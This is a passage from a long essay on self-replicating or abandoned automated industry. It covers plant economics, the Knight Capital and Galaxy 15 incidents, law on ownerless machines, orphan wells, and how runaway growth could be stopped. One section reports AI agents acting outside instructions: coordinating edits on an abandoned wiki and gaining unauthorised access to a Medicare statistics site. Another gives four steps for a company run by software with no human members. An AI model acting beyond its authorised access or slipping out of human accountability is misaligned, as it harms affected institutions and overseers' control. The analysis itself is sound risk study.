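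A plant that hardly grows tends to outlast one that expands, as long as both depend on limited supplies. If people ever found a plant that had been running for years without an owner, it would probably have hardly grown, because expanding plants would have run short of supplies or drawn attention through their orders and electricity use. A plant that hardly grows does less harm, but it may still have the machines and instructions to expand if more parts became available.

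### What income and automatic purchasing change

A plant that sells things can refill its store. Suppose its account holds $6 million when the parent loses interest. Electricity, the site and software cost $200,000 a month, and maintenance uses another $50,000 worth of vitamin parts, at $300,000 a tonne, so the plant spends $250,000 a month.

With no sales, the account lasts two years if the software keeps replacing the parts it uses, or two and a half if it draws on the store first. Either way, the money runs out before the parts do, and the plant can't use the remaining chips without electricity. Sales of $200,000 a month would make the money last ten years. At $250,000 a month, the plant could cover its costs indefinitely, and neither cash nor the original 6 tonnes would limit it. It would stop when a supplier discontinued a part that the software couldn't replace, when the bank closed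 the account, when something broke that the robots couldn't repair, or when a person intervened.

Income helps a plant much less if it tries to double in a year. Adding 1,000 tonnes of machinery takes $12 million of vitamin parts, which adds $1 million a month to the plant's spending. With sales of $250,000 a month, the plant would run out of money in six months and out of stored parts less than two months later.

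Software that spent only the surplus would avoid this, but profits would then limit the plant's growth. Sales of $280,000 a month leave $30,000, which buys a tenth of a tonne of vitamin parts, enough for 2.5 tonnes of machinery each month. At that rate the plant grows 3 per cent a year, and if sales and costs rose in proportion to the machinery, it would double in about 23 years. A much more profitable plant, with sales of $400,000 a month, would double in about five. An abandoned factory that spent only its surplus would therefore grow slowly, like a small business, unless its products sold extremely well.

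All this assumes that the purchasing software works. It could instead keep ordering a part the plant no longer used, or accept any price a supplier asked. A spending limit would contain such mistakes if it could block an order.

### Knight Capital and Galaxy 15

Two documented cases show machines carrying on with work that nobody wanted, though neither involved self-replication. In the shorter one, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after it accidentally revived code that it had stopped using in 2003. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published its account of the events as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The old code divided a customer's order into smaller ones, sent them to the market, and used a counter to track when the order was complete. Knight left this code on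 its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the old code would still work.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused a signal that had once switched on an old piece of code. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the signal started the new code on seven servers and the old code on the eighth. The old code no longer received a count of completed trades, so it kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on.

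In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. Many of these positions passed through an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. The firm's main monitoring tool depended on somebody watching it and fell behind as trading increased. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't usually read such messages. The SEC noted the emails when it announced a $12 million penalty.

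Knight's system had no automatic way to halt itself, so the firm's own staff had to stop the orders. Before they did, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which triggered the old code on those servers too.

The Knight case shows the danger of leaving a function in place after its last user has gone, because a later change can switch it on again. It can't show that software would run for years without people, since Knight had technicians at work. The instruction to stop can also be in a different part of the system from the machinery it is supposed to stop. In an abandoned factory, one program might control production while another counted the stock in the warehouse. If the count stopped arriving, the factory could go on filling an order it had completed long before.

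The satellite Galaxy 15 lasted much longer. It relayed television channels to cable companies in North America until 5 April 2010, when it stopped responding to commands from its operator, Intelsat. Engineers sent it many thousands more, including commands to switch off its transmitters, but none worked. Intelsat moved its customers to another satellite, and within days Galaxy 15 had no customers left. But its solar panels still supplied power and its antennas pointed at the Earth, and it went on amplifying whatever it received on its frequencies.

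The satellite also began to drift because it no longer received the commands that had kept it in place above the equator. It passed close to other satellites that used the same frequencies, and their operators had to move them or reroute signals to prevent interference.

This finally ended because one routine job still depended on people on the ground. Galaxy 15 kept itself steady with spinning wheels, which gradually sped up as they countered the slight pressure of sunlight. Engineers would normally have sent commands to slow them down. Without those commands, the wheels reached their limit, months later than engineers had first expected. The satellite lost its orientation, its panels turned away from the Sun and its battery ran flat. The loss of power reset the electronics, and on 23 December Galaxy 15 started responding to commands again. Intelsat later returned it to service. Nobody had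 designed the wheels as a safeguard, but they worked like a crude expiring permission because the satellite could not keep running indefinitely without commands from the ground.

For much of the 45 minutes, people at Knight could have stopped the orders but didn't understand where they were coming from. Intelsat's engineers understood their problem within days but couldn't fix it for more than eight months, partly because Galaxy 15 made its own electricity. A plant with its own solar panels would likewise still have power if nobody paid the bills, at least until the panels or batteries wore out.

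### AI agents that acted unnoticed in 2026

The Knight software and Galaxy 15 followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so its owner may not know what to look for. The public learned in 2026 that agents at OpenAI, a leading AI company, had been acting outside their instructions for weeks or months.

In May and June, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents appear to have coordinated there and that nobody outside OpenAI discovered it until late August. People had abandoned the wiki, which helps explain why no one complained. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes it as a message board where thousands of agents traded answers to a timed test. Volunteers then searched for similar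 traces and linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts. Much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, and nobody has established whose agents were active on most of the newly found sites.

OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Its officials had known for weeks, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026). The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, which could explain confusion about what to report but hardly justifies silence.

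The delay was longer when an agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics site belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, as part of an internal test. Documents released in parliament give the dates, which ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Australia's professional body for computing, arranges into a timeline:

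| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | 88 |

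OpenAI found the incident only by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It attributed the month-long delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The site held no individual medical or financial records, but the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI sent its warning to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

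These agents were very different from an abandoned industry. They ran on computers that OpenAI owned, powered and could switch off, and they neither earned money nor made anything physical. But the incidents suggest that people can be slow to notice what such agents do. OpenAI has a security team and kept records of its agents' actions, yet it took up to 54 days to find the Medicare access. An abandoned plant might keep equally good records, but nobody would review them.

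A plant's power use, heat and deliveries would make it harder to overlook. People might still not realize that it had no owner, since it would look much like any other factory.

How much a delay matters depends on the doubling time. A system that doubled every year would grow by about 17 per cent in 83 days, and whoever found it would face much the same problem as on the first day. The system would grow to about 36 times its original size in the same period if it doubled every 16 days, which Binder calculated as an energy limit for a very lightweight solar industry.

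### Firms that supply one another

A single plant depends on outside suppliers, but several automated firms might supply one another. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a blog essay he labels as speculation, describes one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will sell its product for money, or trade it for the other's product if the price is low enough. The two companies could then keep trading and growing whether or not anyone else had a use for steel or robots.

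The example works because it includes only steel and robots. The loop can physically grow only if a robot produces more steel in its working life than is needed to build another robot. This is the same as requiring a reproduction number above one, but with two owners instead of one. Real mining robots also need chips, lubricants and electricity. If the two companies had to buy these elsewhere, they would need something to sell outside the loop.

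Suppose the firms in a group pass the same money back and forth, and 4 per cent of it goes to outside suppliers in each round. If no money comes in, half of it is gone after 17 rounds. Like a country, the group has to export enough to pay for its imports. Splitting the plant into several companies doesn't remove the need for vitamin parts, although a bigger group could make more of them itself.

Alexander doubts that anyone would deliberately create a loop of companies that serves no one. The first companies sold things to people, later companies sold things to those companies, and each new layer arose because it served the one before. Nobody has a demand for such a loop, so he concludes that one could form only by accident. He doesn't know whether a whole economy's worth of firms could fall into one, but says a single loop would be enough.

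In one small case of automated trade running unchecked, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. One program set its price just below its rival's, and the rival set its own at about 1.27 times the first, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. This continued until people noticed. The programs exchanged only numbers, whereas a production loop would have to deliver real goods in every round and so could break down in far more ways.

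Alexander's other route is gradual drift. With a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, a slight mismatch at each layer could add up to a large one. If each layer spent 2 per cent of its effort on things the next layer didn't need, only about 13 per cent of the mine's effort would serve people. Real firms have customers who complain and switch suppliers, which should correct many of these mismatches, but less so if software also does the buying.

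The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that ordinary competition could produce the same result without an accident. In his story of a "production web", companies start using software that advises managers, then find they do better if the software gives the orders. The most automated companies outcompete the rest. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, and people find it hard to tell whether any of this still benefits them. By the time people are sure it doesn't, the firms are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The firms eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

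In Critch's story, nobody abandons the companies. Shareholders and directors may still exist, and at each step they have a reason to approve the next one. This is a more plausible account of how automation might start than an accidental loop, because firms do copy whatever makes their competitors profitable. The later steps are less plausible, because governments regularly close profitable businesses that poison the water, and the story requires them to lose that ability before the damage becomes obvious. It also requires the production web to reach something close to full closure, which no group of machines has done.

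*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain how governments might lose that ability. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most work, people would earn a smaller share of income, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. A state that raised most of its revenue from automated firms would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, since people who have lost economic power have more trouble defending their political power.

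The argument assumes that people lose their income from property as well as from work, but not that any machine disobeys or any company loses its owner. Citizens who owned the automated firms, directly or through the state, could keep both their spending power and an interest in how the firms behaved. Alexander similarly calls humans the "stockholders of last resort". Kulveit and colleagues would reply that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. That seems correct, though wealthy owners have usually managed to get states to enforce them.

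### Does production need human buyers?

An obvious objection to all these scenarios is that production makes no sense without customers. Machines that serve as tools want nothing and are no worse off switched off than running. If only people want things, an economy needs people to buy its products, however few of them it employs. A reader called Graeme, in the first comment under *Ascended Economy?*, added that there are billions of consumers and that even very rapid automation would leave millions of extremely rich ones.

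The objection describes well why firms produce things today. People's purchases directly support about four fifths of output, according to Binder's figure for current consumption. If those purchases stopped, most firms would lose their revenue, and so would their suppliers. A chain of automated companies with human customers at the end would shut down from that end backwards, as each company lost its buyer.

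A sale requires an order and a payment, but nobody has to want the goods. Purchasing software that orders 2 tonnes of bearings creates demand for them, whether or not anyone still cares about the machines they go into. A tool can also keep pursuing a goal after the person who set it has gone, as the factories do in Dick's "Autofac". Alexander imagines a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to support mathematical research. The charity would be a buyer with no human behind it, and it would matter to the economy in proportion to its money. An abandoned division with $6 million in the bank is a small buyer of the same sort, but without sales it can keep buying only until the money runs out.

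A fully automated loop would not need human customers. It would consist entirely of firms investing in more production, and official statistics could record it as economic growth. Today, such a loop would stop for lack of human workers before it ran short of human customers, because people still do essential work in every industry.

Human buyers also don't guarantee human control. Customers who order parts from a website don't know whether anyone manages the factory, and most would not ask. Governments might pay everyone an income so that automated firms still had people to sell to. This would protect the customers' standard of living but give them no say over production. Alexander describes a ride-hailing program with no company behind it, which takes a small share of each fare and pays whoever supplies its computing power. Riders and drivers would keep it running by using it.

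Sales to ordinary customers could keep the plant in the abandoned research division running indefinitely, rather than for only two years. An ownerless factory would be most likely to survive if it made something people were happy to pay for, at least while people still buy most of what industry makes.

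## Who is responsible for machines whose owner no longer exists?

When a company fails, American and British law normally pass its property to someone else, so an abandoned plant would usually still have a legal owner. But that owner might not know about the plant, might have no staff, or might refuse to take charge of it. Neither country has a rule written for an ownerless factory that is still running.

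Suppose the abandoned research division is a small subsidiary that owns the plant, the robots and the bank account. What happens next depends on whether the subsidiary goes bankrupt or simply ceases to exist.

### Bankruptcy in the United States

In an American liquidation, a trustee takes charge of the company's property, sells what is worth selling and pays the creditors. The trustee would need the court's permission to keep the plant running in the meantime, so an ordinary bankruptcy would probably end with someone selling the machines or switching them off.

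However, Section 554 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is burdensome or of little value to the estate (the pool of property that the trustee manages), after notice and a hearing. An automated plant could qualify if it needed an expensive clean-up or if its machines were too specialised to sell. Abandoned property goes to someone with a right to possess it, often the bankrupt company. In that case, the company would own the factory again but would probably have no money or employees.

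Property that the company listed in its bankruptcy papers but the trustee never dealt with also goes back to the company when the case closes. Property missing from the list stays in the estate unless the court orders otherwise. A company could easily leave a forgotten division off the list. That division's plant would then belong to the estate of a closed case, with no trustee managing it, until somebody found it and asked the court to reopen the case.

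In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property. Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, had gone bankrupt with about 470,000 gallons of contaminated oil at two sites, one in New Jersey and one in New York. The trustee abandoned both. At the New York site he removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, and the authorities there spent about $2.5 million on decontamination. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law or regulation reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from "identified hazards".

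According to a footnote, this exception is narrow and doesn't cover "speculative or indeterminate" future violations. Leaking tanks of toxic oil clearly fall within it, but a factory making pumps probably doesn't unless it also stores dangerous chemicals or breaches a permit. The risk that the factory will one day expand without limit seems too speculative to qualify.

Justice Rehnquist argued in his dissent that the trustee would almost always need only to warn the authorities, who could then step in. He made an exception for rare emergencies that only the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite sitting on a furnace in the basement of a school. A warning about an automated plant would work only if the trustee understood what the plant was doing and the authorities knew how to stop it.

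### Dissolution in Britain

If a British company stops filing its annual paperwork, the registrar can eventually strike it off the register and dissolve it without anyone first checking what it owns. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, everything the company owned then passes automatically to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods, so the Crown could own a working factory without knowing it.

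The Crown can disclaim the property, which means refusing to own it. It has three years to do so, starting when its representative first learns that the property may have passed to it. If nobody reports the plant, the three years never begin. Someone with an interest in the property can demand a decision within 12 months, though a court can allow longer.

The Crown can lose its right to disclaim property by taking possession of it. An official who took over the plant to shut it down might therefore leave the Crown with the plant and its liabilities, which gives a cautious official good reason not to intervene.

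The Government Legal Department, which handles such property in most of England and Wales, may disclaim contaminated property, dangerous buildings and potential liabilities. It will usually disclaim a commercial lease too, according to its guidance *Refer a commercial lease for disclaimer (BVC3)*, so the Crown probably wouldn't keep a plant on a rented site either. But the Crown could keep the division's $6 million and disclaim only the plant. Once the bank handed over the money, the plant could no longer pay for electricity or parts, unless its sales still brought in cash through another account.

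A disclaimer ends the dissolved company's rights and liabilities in the property. Freehold land then returns to the Crown through a separate process called escheat, because all land in England ultimately belongs to the Crown. Escheat doesn't apply to robots, and the Act doesn't specify a new owner for them. A court can transfer them to someone who is entitled to them or who still has a liability connected with them. A liquidator can also disclaim burdensome property before the company dissolves, as LexisNexis' *Disclaimer, dissolution and bona vacantia* explains.

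In the High Court case *Robert Lulham & Anor v The Crown State Commissioners* (2025), a married couple had lost a building in Kent after the company through which they owned its freehold was dissolved in February 2010. Nobody had filed the company's annual returns. Its registered address was their solicitors' office, and the couple received no reminders. The Crown disclaimed the freehold in March 2022. The Crown Estate, which deals with land after escheat, then refused to do anything that might count as managing, possessing or owning the building, saying it should not be "the guarantor of last resort" for failed companies. The couple asked the court to give them the freehold, but the judge rejected both of their arguments under the Companies Act.

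A block of flats can go without a landlord for a while. The Crown Estate's policy of not managing property left without an owner would matter more if the building contained machines that were still ordering parts, because switching them off would be an act of management.

### Who could switch the machines off?

The table applies these rules to the abandoned division. No court has considered such a case, so the entries are interpretations of the law.

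| Situation | Who should act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company exists but has forgotten the plant | Its directors | Knowledge that the plant is running |
| A US trustee has taken charge of the plant | The trustee | Possibly passwords and technical knowledge |
| The trustee has abandoned the plant | The bankrupt company | Money and staff |
| The company left the plant off its US bankruptcy list and the case has closed | Nobody, until the case reopens | Knowledge and an active trustee |
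| The Crown owns the plant without knowing it | Nobody, until someone reports the plant | Knowledge |
| The Crown has disclaimed the plant | Possibly a landlord or regulator | An owner willing to take charge |

The power company has no duty to cut off a plant that pays its bills. Fire services and environmental regulators have stronger powers, but they can generally use them only when there is a hazard or a breach of the law. A plant that paid its bills, broke no rules and grew slowly would therefore be the hardest to deal with.

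### What orphaned oil wells show

Oil and gas wells show how governments deal with industrial equipment whose owners are gone. The National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) defines an orphan well as a documented well that has no responsible owner and is not adequately plugged. Such a well can leak methane into the air or contaminate groundwater.

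Even the number of documented orphan wells varies by source. The National Academies give just under 118,000, based on data from 2022. A survey of states in 2023 found 141,959, up from 92,203 in 2020. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025) attributes most of this increase to better records. It also gives an estimate of 250,000 to 740,000 undocumented wells. If officials can lose track of that many wells, they could plausibly lose track of a factory too, although a working factory is much easier to notice.

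In 2021 Congress set aside $4.677 billion for orphan wells, and by June 2025 states had used the programme to plug 10,257. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, estimates that plugging a well and restoring the surface costs $71,000 on average. At that price, the full $4.677 billion would cover about 66,000 wells, less than half of those documented in 2023. Raimi and Cilento (2026) studied six states in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* and found that some sites cost $1,000 and others more than $1 million.

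Drillers on federal land have to provide a bond, which the government can use for the clean-up if they disappear, but the bonds have been far too small. *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against government waste, calculates that they averaged $3,873 a well in 2023, about 5 per cent of the average clean-up cost. The minimum amounts were set in 1951 and 1960 and had never been raised for inflation, and 82 per cent of bonds were at the minimum.

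A rule of 2024 raised the minimums sharply. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed returning them to their old level, with comments open until 24 August. The bureau has also given companies until 22 June 2027 to meet the higher minimum for statewide bonds, as *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases* announced. The fact sheet's figures show how little either set of minimums would cover for a large operator:

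| | Bond for all of an operator's wells in one state | Bond for one lease |
|---|---|---|
| Old minimum, which the 2026 proposal would restore | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Minimum under the 2024 rule | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Clean-up cost for the median bond | $497,000 | $71,000 |
| Average clean-up cost per bond | $4,686,000 | $994,000 |

The 2024 minimums roughly cover a typical small operator. But they don't rise automatically with the number of wells, so an operator with a hundred wells can post the same statewide bond as one with ten.

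Ownership tends to pass to whoever is least able to pay for the clean-up. In Texas, well-funded companies drill wells and later sell them to smaller companies, some of which go out of business without plugging the wells, according to a policy manager at a reform group quoted in Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. The owner of an automated plant with a large clean-up bill would have the same reason to sell the plant to a company with few assets.

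The comparison with orphan wells fails in one important way, because wells don't multiply. Their number rises when companies abandon more wells or officials find old ones. Even so, IEEFA, an energy research institute, estimates that the cost of plugging Texas's orphan wells has risen by an average of 22 per cent a year since 2016, doubling about every three and a half years. That backlog would stop growing if companies stopped abandoning wells, whereas an abandoned self-replicating system could keep adding to its clean-up bill without any further decision by a company.

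A bond that covered the full cost of dismantling one plant would cover half the cost after the number of plants doubled once, and about 6 per cent after it doubled four times. If the number doubled every year, coverage would fall to 5 per cent, the level of the old federal well bonds, in a little over four years. To maintain full coverage, somebody would have to add to the bond before each new plant started work, and there would be nobody to do this if the plants had no owner.

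Waiting would also be riskier with a self-replicating plant than with a well. Raimi and Cilento put the total clean-up cost in their study at about $145 million and the benefits at only $30 million to $40 million, although they warn that the data are limited. A government might therefore reasonably leave a low-risk well until it has dealt with worse ones. If it left a plant in the same way, a problem that was cheap to fix could become expensive. But a plant contains machines that somebody might want to buy, so a creditor or landlord has more reason to claim it than to claim a dry well.

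### Could a company have no human members?

So far, the company has dissolved or gone bankrupt because people stopped looking after it. Software might prevent this by filing the annual return and paying the fees itself. The company would then stay on the register, so the rules on dissolved companies would not apply.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law might already allow software to run a company that has no human members. He started with the limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. The founder would set one up in four steps:

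1. Form an LLC and become its only member.
2. Write an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the software's decisions.
3. Transfer the software and other assets to the company.
4. Resign, leaving the company with no members.

The company would be a legal person even though the software would not, so the software could in effect own property, sign contracts and go to court through the company. A model law that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, because the model law doesn't list it among the rules that members cannot change. He has also described an arrangement in which two companies own each other, so that each formally has a member.

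Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would be especially useful for crime and terrorism because nobody could imprison them or deter them with punishment. Officials would struggle to tell them from other companies, since many places let people hide who controls a company. He also doubted that governments would close the loophole, because states and countries compete for company registration fees. If one tightened its rules, a company could move to another.

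The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied to Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes don't really permit a company without members and that courts would be unlikely to read them that way. His argument seems stronger on the 90-day rule. The model law defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a court would have good reason to doubt that such an agreement could keep a company in existence with no members. The two-company version is harder to dismiss, although a court could still treat it as a sham.

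Other laws make such companies harder to run. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. American banks generally have to identify a person with significant control over a company when it opens an account, but an account opened before the people left would have passed that check. Since March 2025, the US Treasury has exempted American companies from a federal duty to report who owns or controls them, which makes LoPucki's concern about hidden control more relevant in the United States.

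The usual answer to LoPucki's point about punishment is that a court can fine the company, freeze its account or seize its property. This would work well against an automated factory, which has a fixed address and a lot of equipment, but less well against a company whose main assets were software and digital money. In both cases, someone would first have to bring a complaint.

### Rules for machines and AI

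The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It generally requires machines to have an emergency stop. Control systems that can change their own behaviour must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

The regulation is stricter about mobile machines that work autonomously, such as driverless trucks. They must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor and stop them remotely, and they must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. This comes close to what an abandoned plant would need, but the requirement doesn't cover fixed robot arms, and the function can be active when nobody is watching.

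Most of the regulation's duties fall on whoever makes or sells a machine, including a firm that builds machines for its own use. Each new machine therefore needs a manufacturer to take legal responsibility for its safety. If an ownerless plant built copies of its machines in the EU, nobody could take that responsibility, so the copies would be illegal, but this would not stop the plant from building them.

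The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and stop them safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes safety components in electricity supply. It does not include software that only schedules production or buys parts, so such software could run much of an abandoned factory without counting as high-risk.

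American workplace safety law protects employees, so it barely applies to a plant without any. Pollution permits are more useful. Large sources of air pollution need an operating permit that normally lasts no more than five years, and a responsible official must certify at least once a year whether the plant complies. An abandoned plant would eventually miss a certification or renewal, which would give a regulator a reason to visit. However, the permit's expiry would not shut the plant down, and a clean plant might not need such a permit.

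### Machines on the Moon

Under space law, states are ultimately responsible for privately owned machines, even after the owner no longer exists. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. If a company went bankrupt and left a factory running on the Moon, its government would still have to supervise the factory.

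The Outer Space Treaty doesn't define "continuing supervision", so a government might ask for an annual report or monitor every machine. If a company had offices in several countries, those countries might disagree about which was the "appropriate state" to supervise it. A supervisor may also be unable to intervene. Intelsat was supervising Galaxy 15 when the satellite didn't respond to its commands for more than eight months, and a government that relied on a bankrupt company's radio link might do no better.

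If robots build a copy of their factory from lunar soil, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty should cover the copy, because the article applies to activities. But the treaty's rules on liability and control refer mainly to objects that a state has launched or registered, and nobody launched the copy. A state could argue that the copy is an extension of the original factory, but that argument would become less convincing with each generation, as fewer of the parts came from Earth.

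Other states would have limited rights to intervene. The Outer Space Treaty lets them visit installations on the Moon on a reciprocal basis, after giving notice. But a state keeps jurisdiction and control over the objects on its registry, even if the company that operated them has failed. Astronauts from another country could inspect an abandoned factory, but they would normally need the registering state's consent to switch it off.

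## Could a runaway industrial system be stopped, and what damage would it do first?

People could stop any industrial plant that exists today, often just by staying away until something broke. A self-replicating system would be harder to stop if it grew quickly, made its own power and parts, or no longer needed human labour. Before it was stopped, it could cause harm ranging from a chemical leak at one site to the loss of habitats across whole continents. Industrial accidents provide plenty of evidence about harm at single sites, but harm to a region or the planet can only be estimated by calculation, because no machine industry has ever grown without people.

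### Damage at one site, in a region and across the planet

Machines at a single site can do harm without copying themselves if they keep running when nobody is there to deal with a fault. A worn seal on an acid tank could leak for days, and a fire that a night watchman would have reported could spread to the neighbours. Instructions that leave out something obvious can also cause accidents. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the chapter on replication in the report of NASA's 1980 study, describes a hypothetical literal-minded machine that, when told to drive a bulldozer into a car park, does so even if the car park is full of cars. Similarly, a robot that collects scrap metal for a furnace might take a neighbour's tractor. A robot would have to leave the site to do that, but purchasing software could wrongly obtain goods by ordering more than the plant can pay for. Such harms could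 kill people nearby, but they are familiar, and the emergency services and the courts can deal with them.

To damage a region, a system would have to replicate until it was among the largest users of power, land or minerals there. The NASA team assumed that a 100-tonne seed would need 1.7 megawatts. If the system doubled every year, it would need about 1.7 gigawatts after ten years, more than most nuclear reactors produce. A solar farm with that average output would cover very roughly 90 to 170 square kilometres of desert. Four years later the system would need 28 gigawatts, close to Britain's average electricity consumption. People would first notice the competition through higher prices for electricity, land and metals if the system paid for what it used, or through machines appearing on other people's land if it didn't.

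The physicist Freeman Dyson's thought experiments give some idea of the space such an industry could take up. *Applications*, another part of the NASA report, describes his imaginary kit for developing countries, a machine "egg" that grows into a complete set of basic industries within a few years. The seller's guarantee holds only if the buyer keeps people out of the construction area while the industry grows. Dyson also considered Moore's seagoing plants and expected them to collide as their numbers grew. Their wrecks would collect on the seabed and along the coast, where they would endanger ships. Other machines could clear the wrecks, but they would have to tell wrecks from working machines, and somebody would have to decide who owned each wreck.

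*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* addresses the worry about strip mining by proposing that machines restore the land after mining it. In another of Dyson's thought experiments, each desert machine records the original landscape and restores it if the site is abandoned. But restoration takes time and energy that a machine could spend copying itself, so any copies that lost the instruction to restore would tend to spread fastest.

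Damage to the whole planet would require a fully self-sufficient industry and time for many more doublings. Starting from 1.7 gigawatts, the industry would need about 20 doublings to reach 2,000 terawatts, a hundred times present human energy use. If that power came from nuclear or fossil fuel, the waste heat alone would amount to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add much less heat, because the sunlight arrives anyway, but at an average of 40 watts per square metre, the panels would cover an area equal to about a third of the world's land. That would destroy more habitat unless the industry built them at sea or in space. Shortages of copper and other minerals might well stop the growth before it reached this scale.

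Such an industry could also make weapons, since much the same factories produce weapons and other machines. The NASA team wondered whether replicated fighting machines would make war too terrible to wage, or make small wars more common because the machines were cheap and no soldiers died. Military capacity is dangerous only if a person or an AI system chooses to use it. Nothing would lead an abandoned pump factory to start making missiles, however large it grew. But a government that controlled a self-replicating industry could arm itself very quickly, even if the industry never escaped human control.

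### The race between growth and removal

Suppose a system has N machines and doubles every T days while people remove r machines a day. Its numbers change at the rate

dN/dt = gN − r, where g = ln 2 / T

so they fall only if people remove more than gN machines a day. With 1,000 machines and a doubling time of one year, gN is 1.9, and removing two a day is enough. With a doubling time of one week, it takes about 99 a day.

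Removing just over the minimum is slow, because the remaining machines keep building. The time until none are left is

t = (1/g) × ln(r / (r − gN))

which gives these results for an initial 1,000 machines:

| Doubling time | Machines removed per day | Time until none are left | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 4.3 years | 3,100 |
| One year | 4 | 11 months | 1,400 |
| One year | 10 | 16 weeks | 1,100 |
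| One week | 100 | 47 days | 4,700 |
| One week | 200 | 7 days | 1,400 |
| One week | 500 | 2 days | 1,100 |

Removing four machines a day instead of two clears the slow system nearly five times as fast and takes less than half the total work.

Delay matters far more for a fast system. If the slow system goes unnoticed for six months, it grows 1.4-fold to about 1,400 machines, and people would have to remove three a day to stop the growth. The fast system would run out of materials within that time. Otherwise it would grow 67 million-fold to 67 billion machines, which at 100 kilograms each would weigh more than three times as much as the steel the world makes in a year, and people would have to remove more than 6 billion a day. Published estimates of the doubling time for an industry that uses present-day methods are mostly around a year or longer, so such an industry would be much closer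 to the slow case.

*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* suggests that people could build "predator" machines to dismantle replicators, and that a linear supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if destruction is much faster than replication. This is true only under some conditions. If each predator needs a day to dismantle a replicator, a hundred predators can remove at most a hundred a day, and a large enough population will outgrow them. If dismantling takes almost no time and searching takes most of it, each predator finds more replicators as they become more common, so a steadily growing number of predators can eventually control the population. The last few replicators are then the hardest to find. With a doubling time of one week, a single survivor that could copy itself would become about 1,000 in ten weeks.

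Unlike a self-contained replicator, a large industrial system can reproduce its machines only as a set, so it could keep reproducing only if every kind of machine in the set survived. Removing the only plant that makes motors could do more to stop it than removing thousands of robots.

### Where people could intervene

People wouldn't have to hunt down every machine. They could cut off something that the whole system needs:

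| What people cut or use | What it does | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Stops machines at once | Batteries, or a power supply of the system's own |
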